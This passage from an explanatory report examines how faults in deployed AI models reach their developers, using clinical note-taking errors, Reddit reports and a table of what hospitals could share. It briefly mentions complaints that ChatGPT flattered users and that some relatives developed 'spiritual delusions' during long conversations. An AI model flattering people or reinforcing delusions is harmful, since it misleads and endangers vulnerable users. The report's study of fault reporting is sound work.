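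It is less certain how well the repairs worked. Over three months, the share of feedback that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, but there were only 107 comments, and the vendor compared complaints with praise, not with the number of notes. Complaints about speakers being mixed up almost disappeared, but only eight comments had mentioned the problem to begin with, and clinicians could also have grown tired of reporting it.

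### Has a fault persisted because nobody reported it?

None of the studies discussed here documents a fault in health care, finance or law that persisted because reports didn't reach the model's developer. The fading risk scores in Bern come close, but researchers had anticipated that problem before deployment.

Some faults, such as invented citations, persist even though developers know about them. Dai and colleagues describe another example, from consumer use. In 2025, people wrote on Reddit about relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long conversations with ChatGPT, often over several weeks. OpenAI responded more slowly than it had to the complaints about flattery. Dai and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the problem was more complex, but also because individual stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company than thousands of similar posts on Twitter. Wan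 and colleagues note that OpenAI later published information about such conversations.

The lack of a documented case in confidential work is weak evidence that such cases are rare. To document one, somebody would have to discover the fault, establish that the developer hadn't known about it, and be free to publish. Suppose 50 such faults exist, and outsiders discover one in five, can show the developer's ignorance in one in five of those, and are free to publish half of those. On average, one case would become public, and the chance of none at all would be more than one in three. People may also not recognise a fault they have seen, as the many unsure respondents in ECRI's survey suggest.

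### What the developer still needs from hospitals

The developer could do some of the work on its own for the weekly-dose error. The table compares what it could achieve without a report to what it could achieve if the hospitals sent a short description of the error and their counts.

| Task | Without a report | With a description and counts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Unlikely, unless somebody thinks of testing weekly drugs | Likely, if someone combines the hospitals' cases |
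| Reproduce it | Possible once engineers suspect it, by varying invented consultations | Easier, if the hospitals can name the likely trigger |
| Estimate its rate | Only in the developer's own tests | Possible, if the hospitals count in the same way and include the number of relevant notes |
| Confirm a fix | Only in the developer's own tests | Possible, if the hospitals count again or rerun their old cases |

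The largest gap is in detecting failures, and a hospital could help close it with one sentence that identifies no patient, such as "the model sometimes changes weekly doses to daily ones when the patient takes many drugs".

A developer would still need the real case when the deployer can't work out what triggers the fault.
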